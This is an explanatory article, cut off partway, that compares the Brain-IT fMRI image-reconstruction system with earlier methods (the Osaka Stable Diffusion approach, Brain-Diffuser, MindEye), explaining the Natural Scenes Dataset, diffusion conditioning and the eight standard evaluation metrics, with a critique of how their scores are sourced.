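# Brain-IT compared with earlier systems that reconstruct images from fMRI scans

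## How an image is reconstructed from a brain scan and how the result is scored

To reconstruct an image from brain activity, researchers record a person's brain while the person looks at a picture, then use only the recording to generate a new image that resembles the picture. Most current work records the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and generates the image with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind text-to-image programs such as Stable Diffusion. Brain-IT, a system from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, takes this approach. Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-IT*, reported that its images resemble the seen pictures more closely than those of earlier systems do, both in content (the objects, people and type of scene) and in layout (where things are, their outlines and their colours).

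In the 2000s, researchers could tell from a scan how a pattern was oriented or roughly what category of thing a person was looking at. Later systems, including one from the same Weizmann group in 2019, produced whole images. Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023), in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, observed that such systems typically recovered either shapes and layout or the category of the objects, but not both together in a complex scene. Their system, Brain-Diffuser, was one of the first to try a diffusion model on the problem.

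### What the scanner records

fMRI does not record nerve cells directly. It detects changes in the oxygen content of the blood, which follow the activity of the nerve cells nearby, so that it measures brain activity only indirectly, as Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of fMRI to Image Reconstruction*, explain. The scanner delivers its signal in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which nearly all the recent systems use, a voxel is 1.8 millimetres on each side and the scanner covers the whole brain once every 1.6 seconds. A cube of that size holds hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, and their separate contributions are lost in the sum.

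The blood also responds slowly. Its oxygen level peaks several seconds after a picture appears and takes longer still to settle, while in NSD a new picture arrives every four seconds. The responses to neighbouring pictures therefore overlap, and someone has to pull them apart before any decoding can start. The usual tool is a general linear model, which treats a voxel's signal over time as a sum of response curves, one for each picture:

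$$s(t) = \sum_k \beta_k \, h(t - t_k) + \text{noise}$$

Here $t_k$ is when picture $k$ appeared, $h$ is the typical rise and fall of the blood response, and $\beta_k$ is the height of the curve that best fits the data. This single number is the voxel's response to the picture. The version of NSD that most decoding papers use adds three refinements, listed in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*: a response curve chosen separately for each voxel, a denoising step, and ridge regression, a form of linear fitting that penalises large coefficients so that noise inflates them less.

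Each presentation of a picture becomes a list of numbers, one per voxel. The length of the list depends on how much of the brain the researchers include. Ozcelik and VanRullen used between 12,682 and 15,724 voxels per person, all from visual areas. Beliy and colleagues used about 40,000, still mainly from parts of the cortex related to vision. The five-hundredth voxel in one person's list does not correspond to the five-hundredth in another's, and the tissue there may respond to something quite different. This is the main reason the earlier diffusion-based systems trained a separate model for each person.

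### The Natural Scenes Dataset

NSD contains scans of eight people from a scanner with a magnetic field of 7 tesla. Most hospital scanners run at 1.5 or 3 tesla. The dataset's entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, *Natural Scenes Dataset*, lists 9,000 to 10,000 different colour photographs and 22,500 to 30,000 trials per person. In each trial, the person was shown one photograph. The photographs come from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with captions.

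A session consisted of 750 trials. In each trial, a photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. The subject kept looking at the centre and reported whether the photograph had appeared before. The 750 trials took 50 minutes, and in papers, "one hour" of data means one such session. The full programme was 40 sessions, or 30,000 trials, enough to show 10,000 photographs three times each. Only four of the eight subjects (1, 2, 5 and 7) finished it, and most published scores are averages over those four.

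Of each finisher's 10,000 photographs, about 9,000 were unique to that person and 1,000 were common to everyone. The shared photographs form the test set, and systems train on the rest. The split has a useful property. A system that trains on several people's scans still meets the test photographs for the first time at the test, because the shared photographs are missing from everybody's training data. (All of them are COCO scenes, though, so the test is silent on other kinds of picture.)

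Researchers usually average a subject's responses to repeated showings of the same test photograph. Averaging three showings reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.7 if the noise in each is independent. The test scans are therefore less noisy than the single trials used to train systems such as MindEye, a 2023 successor to Brain-Diffuser.

The test set also comes in two sizes, 982 and 1,000 photographs. The final sessions of NSD became public only after the 2023 Algonauts Challenge, a contest in predicting brain responses, so papers written before then could use only 37 sessions. Ozcelik and VanRullen, for example, trained on 24,980 trials covering 8,859 photographs and tested on 982 shared photographs, while Beliy and colleagues tested on all 1,000. Several of the older results quoted in the Brain-IT paper were computed on the 982-photograph set. The two sets overlap almost entirely, so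 this should matter little, but it is one reason to be cautious about very small differences between two systems' scores.

### From voxels to image features

The systems compared with Brain-IT use the scan to predict an intermediate description of the picture, rather than mapping voxels directly to pixels. A network trained on the direct mapping would have to learn to predict more than half a million values for each NSD photograph (425 by 425 pixels in three colours) from only about 25,000 noisy trials per person. *A Survey on fMRI-based Brain Decoding for Reconstructing Multimodal Stimuli* (2025) reports that direct mapping often yields blurred or meaningless images.

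The systems share the same basic procedure. Researchers first run each training photograph through an existing image network and keep the resulting numbers, called the photograph's features. They then fit a function that predicts these features from the voxel responses. The function may be a linear regression, with one weight for each pair of voxel and feature, or a large neural network. At test time, the function predicts features from a new scan, and a ready-made generator turns them into a picture. In Brain-Diffuser, Ozcelik and VanRullen trained only the regressions and left the image networks unchanged.

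The features are usually embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an image or a text, computed by a neural network so that similar inputs get similar lists. The most common source in this field is CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for captions. Training moves a photograph's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A photograph of a dog on a beach ends up near the words "a dog on a beach", and so also near other photographs of dogs on beaches.

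The information in such an embedding depends on what captions mention. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MindEye, points out that captions usually leave out features such as colour and the location of objects, so CLIP embeddings mainly capture content. They can keep some spatial information, however. The version of CLIP in Brain-Diffuser describes an image by 257 vectors of 768 numbers each, one for the whole image and 256 for patches of it, and the patch vectors retain some of the layout. *MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024) found that with a larger CLIP network and a generator built for the purpose, the true patch embeddings of a photograph were enough to produce a nearly identical copy of it. But a reconstruction from a scan relies on predicted embeddings. Brain-Diffuser's regression must estimate almost 200,000 numbers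 from about 15,000 voxels, and much of the finer information is lost.

### From features to a picture

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image. An encoder $E$ turns the picture $x_0$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z_0 = E(x_0)$, and a matching decoder $D$ turns latents back into pictures. During training the developers mix the latent with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions:

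$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the proportion. Early on, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the latent is nearly intact; at the last steps it is close to 0 and almost nothing but noise remains. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$, for instance, the mixture is 0.9 times the latent plus 0.44 times the noise, and with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.04$ it is 0.2 times the latent plus 0.98 times the noise. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and has to estimate the noise in it. Training minimises the average squared error of that estimate:

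$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Image generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and part of it is removed. After tens of steps, a clean latent remains, and the decoder turns it into an image.

The symbol $c$ in the formula is the condition, extra information about the picture that the network receives at every step. In a text-to-image program, it is an embedding of the user's text. During training, the condition describes the picture under the noise, which helps the network estimate which part of its input is noise. During generation, the network uses the condition in the same way, so the image develops towards whatever the condition describes. Conditioning on an embedding predicted from a scan means replacing the text embedding with the output of the voxel-to-feature function.

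Often the layout comes instead from the image where denoising starts. A separate part of the system predicts a rough, blurry image with about the right shapes and colours in about the right places. The encoder turns this image into a latent, and the system uses the formula above to add noise up to an intermediate step, then starts denoising there instead of from pure noise. The full process in Brain-Diffuser has 50 steps, and Ozcelik and VanRullen added 37 steps' worth of noise to the rough image, then removed it under the guidance of CLIP embeddings. Some noise is necessary because without it the denoiser would have nothing to remove and would return the blur unchanged, but too much would wipe out the layout. Beliy and colleagues, who also start from a noised rough image, cite work by Kamb and Ganguli showing that diffusion models settle the overall arrangement of an image first and the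 details later. Starting partway through the process keeps the rough image's arrangement and leaves the details to the generator.

### Convincing pictures from weak evidence

The generator can produce a realistic image even when the embedding predicted from the scan is wrong. Brain-Diffuser's generator, Versatile Diffusion, was trained on a collection of about two billion captioned images to produce images that look like them. If the predicted embedding only vaguely suggests an animal on grass, the output still shows both in sharp detail. The generator fills in any details the scan doesn't supply, such as the species, pose and lighting, based on its training.

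An experiment by Ozcelik and VanRullen shows that an image generator can produce a meaningful scene from very little information. They made artificial scans in which every voxel in one brain region was set to 1 and all others to 0, and fed these to Brain-Diffuser. No real scan looks like this, and they first had to rescale the predicted features to a normal size, but the system still produced meaningful scenes. A region that responds to faces gave faces, including some dogs' faces, one that responds to places gave plausible rooms, and V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, gave parks with dense foliage and small figures. These subjects fit what neuroscientists know about the regions, so the voxels did influence the result. But the generator supplied details such as the furniture, since nobody had been looking at these scenes and a pattern of ones and zeros cannot specify such details.

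How realistic a reconstruction looks is therefore poor evidence of how much the system read from the brain. Beliy and colleagues write that images from the systems before theirs look good but often differ in position and colour, and sometimes in content, from the picture the person saw. These differences can be found only by comparing the reconstruction with the original photograph.

### The eight standard metrics

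Since 2023 most papers have made that comparison with the same eight metrics, which Ozcelik and VanRullen reported for Brain-Diffuser. Two of them compare pixels and six compare embeddings, all without human judges. Some are also used for tasks other than reconstructing seen pictures. *AVID* (2026), a dataset for decoding images that people imagine in response to sounds, comes with PixCorr, SSIM and two-way comparisons.

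PixCorr, or pixelwise correlation, takes the pixel values of the original $I$ and of the reconstruction $R$, writes each as one long list, and computes the ordinary correlation between the lists:

$$\text{PixCorr} = \frac{\text{Cov}(I, R)}{\sigma_I\, \sigma_R}$$

The score is the covariance of the two lists of pixel values divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 for identical images and around 0 for unrelated ones, so higher is better. Brightening the whole reconstruction or raising its contrast evenly doesn't change the score unless some pixels hit the limits of the scale.

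SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows of the two images and averages over the windows:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_I \mu_R + C_1}{\mu_I^2 + \mu_R^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{IR} + C_2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2 + C_2}$$

In each window, $\mu_I$ and $\mu_R$ are the mean pixel values, $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{IR}$ is the covariance. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical images score 1, and higher is again better. Beliy and colleagues compute SSIM on greyscale versions of the images, so colour doesn't directly affect the score.

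Four more metrics, Alex(2), Alex(5), Incep and CLIP, are two-way identification scores. Each starts from an original photograph and two reconstructions: the one the system made from the scan of that photograph, and one it made from the scan of some other test photograph. A neural network turns all three images into embeddings. The system wins the comparison if the original correlates more strongly with its own reconstruction than with the other one. The rival is always another reconstruction, never another photograph. *See Through Their Minds* (2024) describes the full procedure, in which every reconstruction in the test set takes its turn as the rival. With $N$ test photographs, $f$ for the network and $r$ for correlation, the score is

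$$\text{Two-way} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\big[\, r(f(I_i), f(R_i)) > r(f(I_i), f(R_j)) \,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and as 0 when it does not. Higher is better, and a system that guessed at random would score 50%. For 982 photographs the sum runs over 963,342 comparisons.

The table below is a simplified example with three photographs and invented numbers. Each row shows how strongly one original correlates with each of the three reconstructions.

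| Original photograph | Reconstruction from the dog scan | Reconstruction from the kitchen scan | Reconstruction from the bus scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | **0.62** | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Kitchen | 0.10 | **0.41** | 0.45 |
| Bus | 0.28 | 0.33 | **0.70** |

The dog photograph correlates at 0.62 with its own reconstruction, higher than with the other two reconstructions (0.15 and 0.30), so the system wins both comparisons. It also wins both for the bus photograph. For the kitchen photograph, it wins one comparison (0.41 against 0.10) and loses the other, because the reconstruction from the bus scan resembles the kitchen slightly more, at 0.45. The system therefore wins five comparisons out of six, or 83%. The margins don't affect the score, which would still be 83% if the dog reconstruction correlated at 0.95 with its original.

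The two remaining metrics, Eff and SwAV, use no rival. A network embeds the original and the reconstruction, and the metric is the correlation distance between the embeddings, averaged over the test set:

$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - r(f(I_i), f(R_i))\big)$$

These are distances, so lower is better, and a perfect copy would score 0.

| Metric | What it compares | Better | Usual group |
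|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | Pixel values | Higher | Low-level |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | Higher | Low-level |
| Alex(2) | Two-way identification, second layer of AlexNet | Higher | Low-level |
| Alex(5) | Two-way identification, fifth layer of AlexNet | Higher | Low-level |
| Incep | Two-way identification, last pooling layer of Inception-V3 | Higher | High-level |
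| CLIP | Two-way identification, output of CLIP's image network | Higher | High-level |
| Eff | Correlation distance, EfficientNet-B1 | Lower | High-level |
| SwAV | Correlation distance, SwAV-ResNet50 | Lower | High-level |

AlexNet, Inception-V3 and EfficientNet-B1 are networks built to classify photographs, and SwAV is a method for training an image network without labels. The early layers of such networks respond mostly to edges, textures and patches of colour, and the late layers mostly to kinds of object. The metrics are therefore grouped into low-level and high-level. *MindAligner* (2025) gives the usual explanation that low-level metrics measure texture and structure, roughly the layout of an image, and high-level metrics measure meaning, roughly its content.

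None of the eight measures directly tests where an object is. PixCorr comes closest because it compares pixels at the same position, but it doesn't measure how far an object has moved. For example, the original might be a black picture with a white square covering a tenth of it. If the reconstruction shows the same square shifted sideways by half its width, PixCorr falls from 1 to 0.44. If the square is shifted by its full width, so that the two squares no longer overlap, PixCorr is −0.11, and it is still −0.11 if the square has moved to the far corner. Wrong colours or a wrong background can also lower PixCorr.

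The high-level metrics can completely miss the loss of an image's layout. Ozcelik and VanRullen ran Brain-Diffuser on subject 1 without its rough image, starting the diffusion from pure noise. The resulting pictures had the right content but lacked information about where objects were. PixCorr dropped from 0.305 to 0.143 and Alex(2) from 96.7% to 85.6%, while the CLIP score was 92.6%, against 92.5% for the complete system. Even Alex(5), which is usually grouped with the low-level metrics, was still 93.0%. Measuring how far a reconstructed object is from its original position would require locating it in both images, which none of the standard metrics does.

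## Osaka University: Stable Diffusion driven by linear regression

*High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity* (Takagi and Nishimoto, 2023) used linear regression to connect brain scans to Stable Diffusion. Takagi and Nishimoto released the preprint from Osaka University in November 2022, four months before the Brain-Diffuser preprint, and presented the work in 2023 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. They used Stable Diffusion as released and fitted only the regression weights.

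Besides reconstructing images, the two researchers predicted each voxel's response from the numbers inside Stable Diffusion at different stages of denoising, to find out which parts of the program correspond to which parts of the visual cortex. That aim helps to explain the simple design, since a linear link between a brain region and a component of the program is easy to interpret.

### Two regions and two regressions

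When Stable Diffusion starts from a rough picture, it takes as input the picture's latent $z$ and a text embedding $c$ from CLIP's text network. Takagi and Nishimoto predicted both from the scan, using different voxels for each.

They predicted $z$ from the early visual cortex, where cells respond to edges and contrasts at particular places in the field of view. They predicted $c$ from higher areas of the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, which respond more to kinds of objects and scenes. *Diffusion Models for Computational Neuroimaging* (2025) describes the early areas as supplying a low-resolution image and the higher areas as supplying the conditioning. During training, the target for $c$ was the embedding of the photograph's COCO caption. The subjects never saw the captions, so the regression had to rely on whatever parts of their response to a picture correlate with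 the words people use to describe it.

Both predictions used ridge regression. Let $X_{\text{early}}$ and $X_{\text{ventral}}$ be tables of voxel responses with one row per training trial, and let $Z$ and $C$ hold the latents and the text embeddings of the photographs in those trials. Leaving out constant terms, the weights for the latent are

$$\hat W_z = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Z - X_{\text{early}} W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = \left(X_{\text{early}}^\top X_{\text{early}} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X_{\text{early}}^\top Z$$

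and the weights $\hat W_c$ follow from the same formula with $X_{\text{ventral}}$ and $C$ in place of $X_{\text{early}}$ and $Z$. For a new scan, the predictions are simply

$$\hat z = x_{\text{early}} \hat W_z, \qquad \hat c = x_{\text{ventral}} \hat W_c$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. With a single voxel $x$ and a single target $z$, the solution is $w = \sum xz \,/\, (\sum x^2 + \lambda)$. If $\sum xz = 50$ and $\sum x^2 = 100$, ordinary regression ($\lambda = 0$) gives a weight of 0.5, while $\lambda = 100$ halves it to 0.25. The penalty pulls every prediction towards the average of the training photographs, which is blurry because it blends many different pictures. The pull is strongest where the voxels carry little information.

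The predictions were weak. For the latent, the average correlation between predicted and true values across all entries ranged from 0.145 in subject 7 to 0.239 in subject 1, who also had the cleanest scans. For the text embedding, it ranged from 0.295 to 0.341. A correlation of 0.24 means the prediction accounts for about 6% of the variation in a value across pictures.

### Combining layout and content

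Stable Diffusion's decoder can turn the predicted latent directly into a picture. Takagi and Nishimoto found that such pictures resembled the originals well in low-level features but did not capture their content. The full method therefore uses the picture only as the starting point for diffusion. It adds noise for 40 of the 50 steps, slightly more than the 37 in Brain-Diffuser, and then removes it, guided by the predicted text embedding.

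At each step, the denoiser makes two estimates of the noise, one with the condition and one with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \hat c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The guidance scale $s$ was 5, the default in the public code. A scale above 1 makes the picture follow the text more closely, which is useful when a person has typed the text. Here the condition is an uncertain estimate, so the scale amplifies the effects of both its errors and its correct parts.

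### The test and the original scores

Takagi and Nishimoto fitted separate regressions for subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7 of NSD, with the same numbers of training trials and test photographs as in Brain-Diffuser. They generated five pictures from each test scan, differing only in random noise. They averaged the five pictures' similarity to the original photograph and counted a win when this average was higher than that of the five pictures from another scan. The score therefore reflects the system's typical output rather than its best.

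*Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, a follow-up report by Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), lists the original system's scores by subject. Averaged over the four subjects, two-way identification accuracy was 81.4% with the second layer of AlexNet, 81.5% with the fifth, 74.3% with Inception-V3 and 76.8% with the final layer of CLIP. On AlexNet's second layer, subject 1 had the best score (85.1%) and subject 7 the worst (77.5%), in line with how well the regressions predicted their latents.

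Six people also judged the reconstructions. They saw an original photograph with two reconstructions, one from the matching scan and one from another scan, and chose the one more similar to the photograph. The MindEye2 paper, by Scotti and colleagues, reports a result of 84.29% for the original method.

Takagi and Nishimoto tried two variations that indicate how much detail the regressions extracted. When they replaced the full captions with only the names of the object categories in the photograph, the content of the reconstructions became less accurate, so the text embedding did carry more than a list of objects. They also trained the latent regression on semantic maps, in which each pixel has only a label such as "dog" or "grass", instead of the photographs. Identification accuracy stayed about the same, with slightly better content and slightly lower visual similarity. They call this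 analysis exploratory, but it suggests that the latent predicted from a scan contained little beyond a rough map of where the large regions of the picture were.

### Blurred pictures and the attempts to sharpen them

The most visible fault was blur. Takagi and Nishimoto note that the reconstructions kept the content of the originals but were blurrier than Stable Diffusion's normal output. They concluded that the program's text conditioning is vulnerable to noise in an embedding estimated from a scan. The denoiser was trained on embeddings of sentences, but a regression can produce a list of numbers that no sentence would give.

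Their first remedy was to predict a caption. They used BLIP, a captioning program that extracts features from an image and generates a description from them. They used ridge regression to predict BLIP's features from the scan, this time from six visual regions including parietal and lateral ones, and BLIP then generated the caption from those features. Stable Diffusion received the caption as ordinary text, so even a wrong caption has an embedding that Stable Diffusion can handle.

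Second, they replaced the linear prediction of the latent with a starting picture from an older method built on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator that preceded diffusion models. The method searches for an image whose features in a neural network match those predicted from the scan, which takes far more computation than one matrix multiplication. Third, they also predicted a depth map from the scan, which estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and gave it to Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a further condition.

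The table shows two-way identification averaged over the four subjects, in per cent.

| Version | CLIP, layer 7 | CLIP, layer 12 | CLIP, final layer | AlexNet, layer 2 | AlexNet, layer 5 | AlexNet, layer 7 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 75.9 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 74.3 |
| With decoded captions | 88.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 85.8 |
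| With captions and GAN image | 86.6 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| With captions, GAN image and depth | 85.5 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 84.3 |

The captions raised every score and made by far the largest difference. Adding the GAN image then raised six of the seven averages, but it didn't help every subject. On AlexNet's second layer, subject 7 gained 7.6 points and subject 5 lost 2.5. Adding depth improved only the average for CLIP's final layer and lowered the other six. When the predicted depth was right, images generated from different noise looked much alike, but a wrong depth map badly damaged the images because Stable Diffusion follows the map closely. Another input decoded from the scan therefore helps only if the scan predicts it well enough.

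The follow-up also checked whether the generator might have memorized some test photographs, since about 7% of them were in LAION-5B, the collection of web images behind Stable Diffusion's training data. Without those photographs, the original system's Inception score was still 74.3%. It was 74.5% with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose text encoder was trained on a different dataset. The overlap therefore doesn't explain the results on NSD. Neither check used images of a different kind from NSD's photographs. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) later tested text-guided methods on such images.

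### Where the scores in Brain-IT's table come from

Beliy and colleagues list the Osaka system in their comparison with these scores:

| Low-level metric | Score | High-level metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.246 | Incep | 83.8% |
| SSIM | 0.410 | CLIP | 82.1% |
| Alex(2) | 78.9% | Eff | 0.811 |
| Alex(5) | 85.6% | SwAV | 0.504 |

Brain-IT credits the row to the CVPR paper, but the numbers come from a different version of the system and a different set of metrics. All eight appear in the MindEye2 paper, where Scotti and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier systems from their public code, using all 40 sessions of NSD. According to an appendix to that paper, they ran the Osaka code with decoded captions, from the follow-up report. Because that version was an improvement, the label makes the original system look better at reconstructing content than it was.

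The earlier MindEye paper has a different Osaka row. There, Scotti and colleagues cite the 2022 preprint and leave PixCorr, SSIM, Eff and SwAV blank. Four metrics can be compared across all the sources:

| System and source of the scores | Alex(2) | Alex(5) | Incep | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from the Osaka follow-up | 81.4% | 81.5% | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| Original, as listed in the MindEye paper | 83.0% | 83.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
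| With captions, from the Osaka follow-up | 85.2% | 91.4% | 85.8% | 84.1% |
| With captions, recalculated for the MindEye2 paper and reused for Brain-IT | 78.9% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 82.1% |

For the same version of the system, the recalculated scores are about 2 points lower than Osaka's own on Incep and CLIP, and about 6 points lower on the two AlexNet layers. Osaka used 37 sessions and 982 test photographs, while the MindEye2 team used 40 sessions and 1,000 photographs. Osaka also compared averages over five pictures, which reduces the effect of chance in a single run and so probably raises the score. When systems' scores come from separate papers, differences of a few points may reflect such differences in procedure rather than the quality of the images. The recalculated row is fairer to compare with MindEye2 because one team computed both.

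### Why a poor reconstruction can have a high SSIM

The Osaka system has an SSIM of 0.410 in Brain-IT's table, higher than seven other systems, including MindEye (0.360), Brain-Diffuser (0.365) and NeuroPictor (0.375), which dates from 2024. It does much worse on the other layout metrics. Its Alex(2) score is the lowest of all the systems trained on the full data, almost nine points below the next lowest.

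Part of the explanation may lie in how SSIM treats smooth areas. In the fraction for contrast and structure, the constant $C_2$ is usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a window of clear sky where the original's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the reconstruction is completely flat there, the covariance is zero and the fraction is

$$\frac{0.0009}{0.0001 + 0 + 0.0009} = 0.90$$

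If the generator instead paints crisp clouds with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated to anything in the original, it is

$$\frac{0.0009}{0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.0009} \approx 0.08$$

In a window of foliage where the original's standard deviation is 0.1, the flat patch scores 0.08 and the unrelated texture 0.04. Blur therefore scores about as well as wrong detail in the busy parts of a picture, and much better in the smooth parts. Detail scores better than blur only when it is correct and in the right place.

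Results from other systems show the same effect. The coarse image that MindEye2 predicts before any diffusion has an SSIM of 0.539, against 0.431 for the finished picture, but its CLIP score is only 57.2%, not far above chance. Scotti and colleagues also trained versions of MindEye2 from scratch on 10 or 30 minutes of scans. These versions seem to have produced similar nonsense whatever the input, yet they still did well on SSIM. Conversely, MindEye2's generator makes near-identical copies of photographs from their true embeddings, but these copies have an SSIM of only 0.232. That is well below 0.410, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the test used a different set of photographs.

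It is uncertain how much of the 0.410 is due to smoothness, because the row comes from the version with decoded captions, which Takagi and Nishimoto had introduced to deal with blur. It is clearer that the score doesn't reflect an accurate layout. Scotti and colleagues ran reconstructions through a network that predicts brain activity from images, then correlated its predictions with the activity in the original scans. For V1, which is sensitive to edges and their positions, the correlation was 0.181 for the Osaka reconstructions and 0.362 for Brain-Diffuser's. The difference was smaller in higher visual areas, 0.288 against 0.375, so the Osaka reconstructions were weakest in the properties that SSIM is supposed to measure.

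### A starting point for the comparison

Brain-IT keeps the Osaka system's basic plan, in which one prediction from the scan gives the diffusion model a rough starting picture and another specifies what the picture should contain. Takagi and Nishimoto used a linear map for each person, a text embedding limited to what captions describe, and a generator designed for typed prompts. Later systems replaced each of these, so a comparison between Brain-IT and the Osaka system measures the combined effect of about three years of changes by many groups.

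The Osaka system is also far from the strongest of the earlier ones. Among the systems in Brain-IT's table that trained on the full data, it has the worst value on six of the eight metrics, including all four high-level ones. On Incep it gets 16.2% of the comparisons wrong, while MindEye2 gets 4.6% wrong. Human judges similarly picked the right reconstruction 97.82% of the time for MindEye2 and 84.29% of the time for the original Osaka system, though the two studies used different judges. MindEye2 is also a closer rival because Beliy and colleagues built Brain-IT's semantic branch on its image generator, so a difference between those two systems is better evidence of how well each decodes the scan.

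## Brain-Diffuser and MindEye: a rough image combined with decoded content

Like the Osaka system, Brain-Diffuser and MindEye decode a starting picture and a description of the content separately, but they predict both differently. Ozcelik and VanRullen released Brain-Diffuser as a preprint in March 2023 and published it in *Scientific Reports* that September. Scotti and colleagues released MindEye in May 2023. In each system, one path predicts a blurry image with roughly the right shapes and colours, another predicts CLIP embeddings, and a diffusion model called Versatile Diffusion combines the two. Versatile Diffusion accepts image embeddings as well as text, so the decoded content can include details that a caption would leave out.

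### Brain-Diffuser's rough image

The rough image comes from a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder whose training also makes the latents follow a known probability distribution. The decoder can therefore produce pictures from latents drawn at random. Brain-Diffuser uses a "very deep" version, VDVAE, with 75 layers of latents ordered from coarse to fine. Each layer depends on the coarser ones before it:

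$$p(z) = p(z_0)\, p(z_1 \mid z_0) \cdots p(z_N \mid z_0, \dots, z_{N-1})$$

Ozcelik and VanRullen ran every training photograph through the encoder, kept the latents of the first 31 layers, and fitted a ridge regression to predict these 91,168 numbers from the voxels. For a new scan, the regression predicts the 31 layers, and VDVAE samples the remaining 44 at random, favoring values that are likely given the coarser layers. Predicting more layers made little difference to the results. The decoder turns the layers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels that looks like a vague silhouette of the scene.

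The latents contain at least as many numbers as the picture's 12,288 pixel values. Their advantage is probably that they are ordered from coarse to fine, so the regression can predict mainly the coarse structure and the decoder can fill in the fine detail.

### Its image and text embeddings

Two more sets of regressions predict the content. One predicts the 257 image vectors described earlier, and the other predicts 77 text vectors of 768 numbers each, which CLIP computes from the photograph's COCO captions. Versatile Diffusion starts from the rough image, enlarged to 512 by 512 pixels and mixed with noise. At each step, the denoiser applies cross-attention, the operation that brings a condition into its computation, to both embeddings and mixes the results with a weight of 0.6 for the image and 0.4 for the text.

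The image embedding matters more than the text embedding. When Ozcelik and VanRullen left out the image embedding for subject 1, the CLIP score fell from 92.5% to 84.5% and the pictures became blurry. Without the text embedding, the score fell only to 91.2%. The text still helped with some images. For a photograph of one skier, the full system generated one person, while the version without text generated two.

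The Osaka researchers chose in advance which brain areas would supply layout and which would supply content. Brain-Diffuser's regressions use all the visual voxels, but their weights show a similar division. The weights for the rough image are relatively large in the early areas, V1 to V4, while those for the CLIP embeddings are relatively large in the areas that respond to faces, words, places and bodies. This difference between areas is much smaller for CLIP's image embedding than for its text embedding, which fits the idea that the image embedding retains some layout.

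### Contrastive training in MindEye

MindEye replaces the regressions with a large neural network. Its first layer reduces a subject's voxels (15,724 for subject 1) to 4,096 numbers. Four further blocks process these, and a last layer expands them to the same 257 image vectors that Brain-Diffuser predicts. The network has about 940 million parameters and fewer than 25,000 training trials per person. Scotti and colleagues found that the larger versions did better on the test photographs, despite the risk of memorising the training data.

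Part of the training is contrastive: the network learns to match each scan with its own photograph among the others in a batch. Let $p_i$ be the embedding predicted from scan $i$ and $t_i$ the CLIP embedding of photograph $i$, both scaled to length 1. In its basic form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(p_i \cdot t_i / \tau)}{\sum_m \exp(p_i \cdot t_m / \tau)}$$

plus the same expression with scans and photographs exchanged. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences count. Suppose a scan's similarity is 0.8 to its own photograph and 0.6 and 0.2 to two others. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.88, so the network gives the right photograph a probability of 88%. Training pushes this towards 100%.

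Two refinements help with the small amount of data. For the first third of training, the researchers blend pairs of scans, and the network has to match each blend to both photographs in the proportions used to blend the scans. After that, they replace the all-or-nothing targets with graded ones based on how similar the photographs' CLIP embeddings are, so two photographs of zebras count as near matches instead of as wrong.

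### The diffusion prior

An embedding that works well for matching can still be unsuitable for a generator. If all three similarities in the example drop by 0.3, to 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the probability is still 88%, because the loss depends only on the differences between them. The loss therefore doesn't penalize predicted embeddings for lying in a separate region from real CLIP image embeddings, which Versatile Diffusion learned to generate pictures from.

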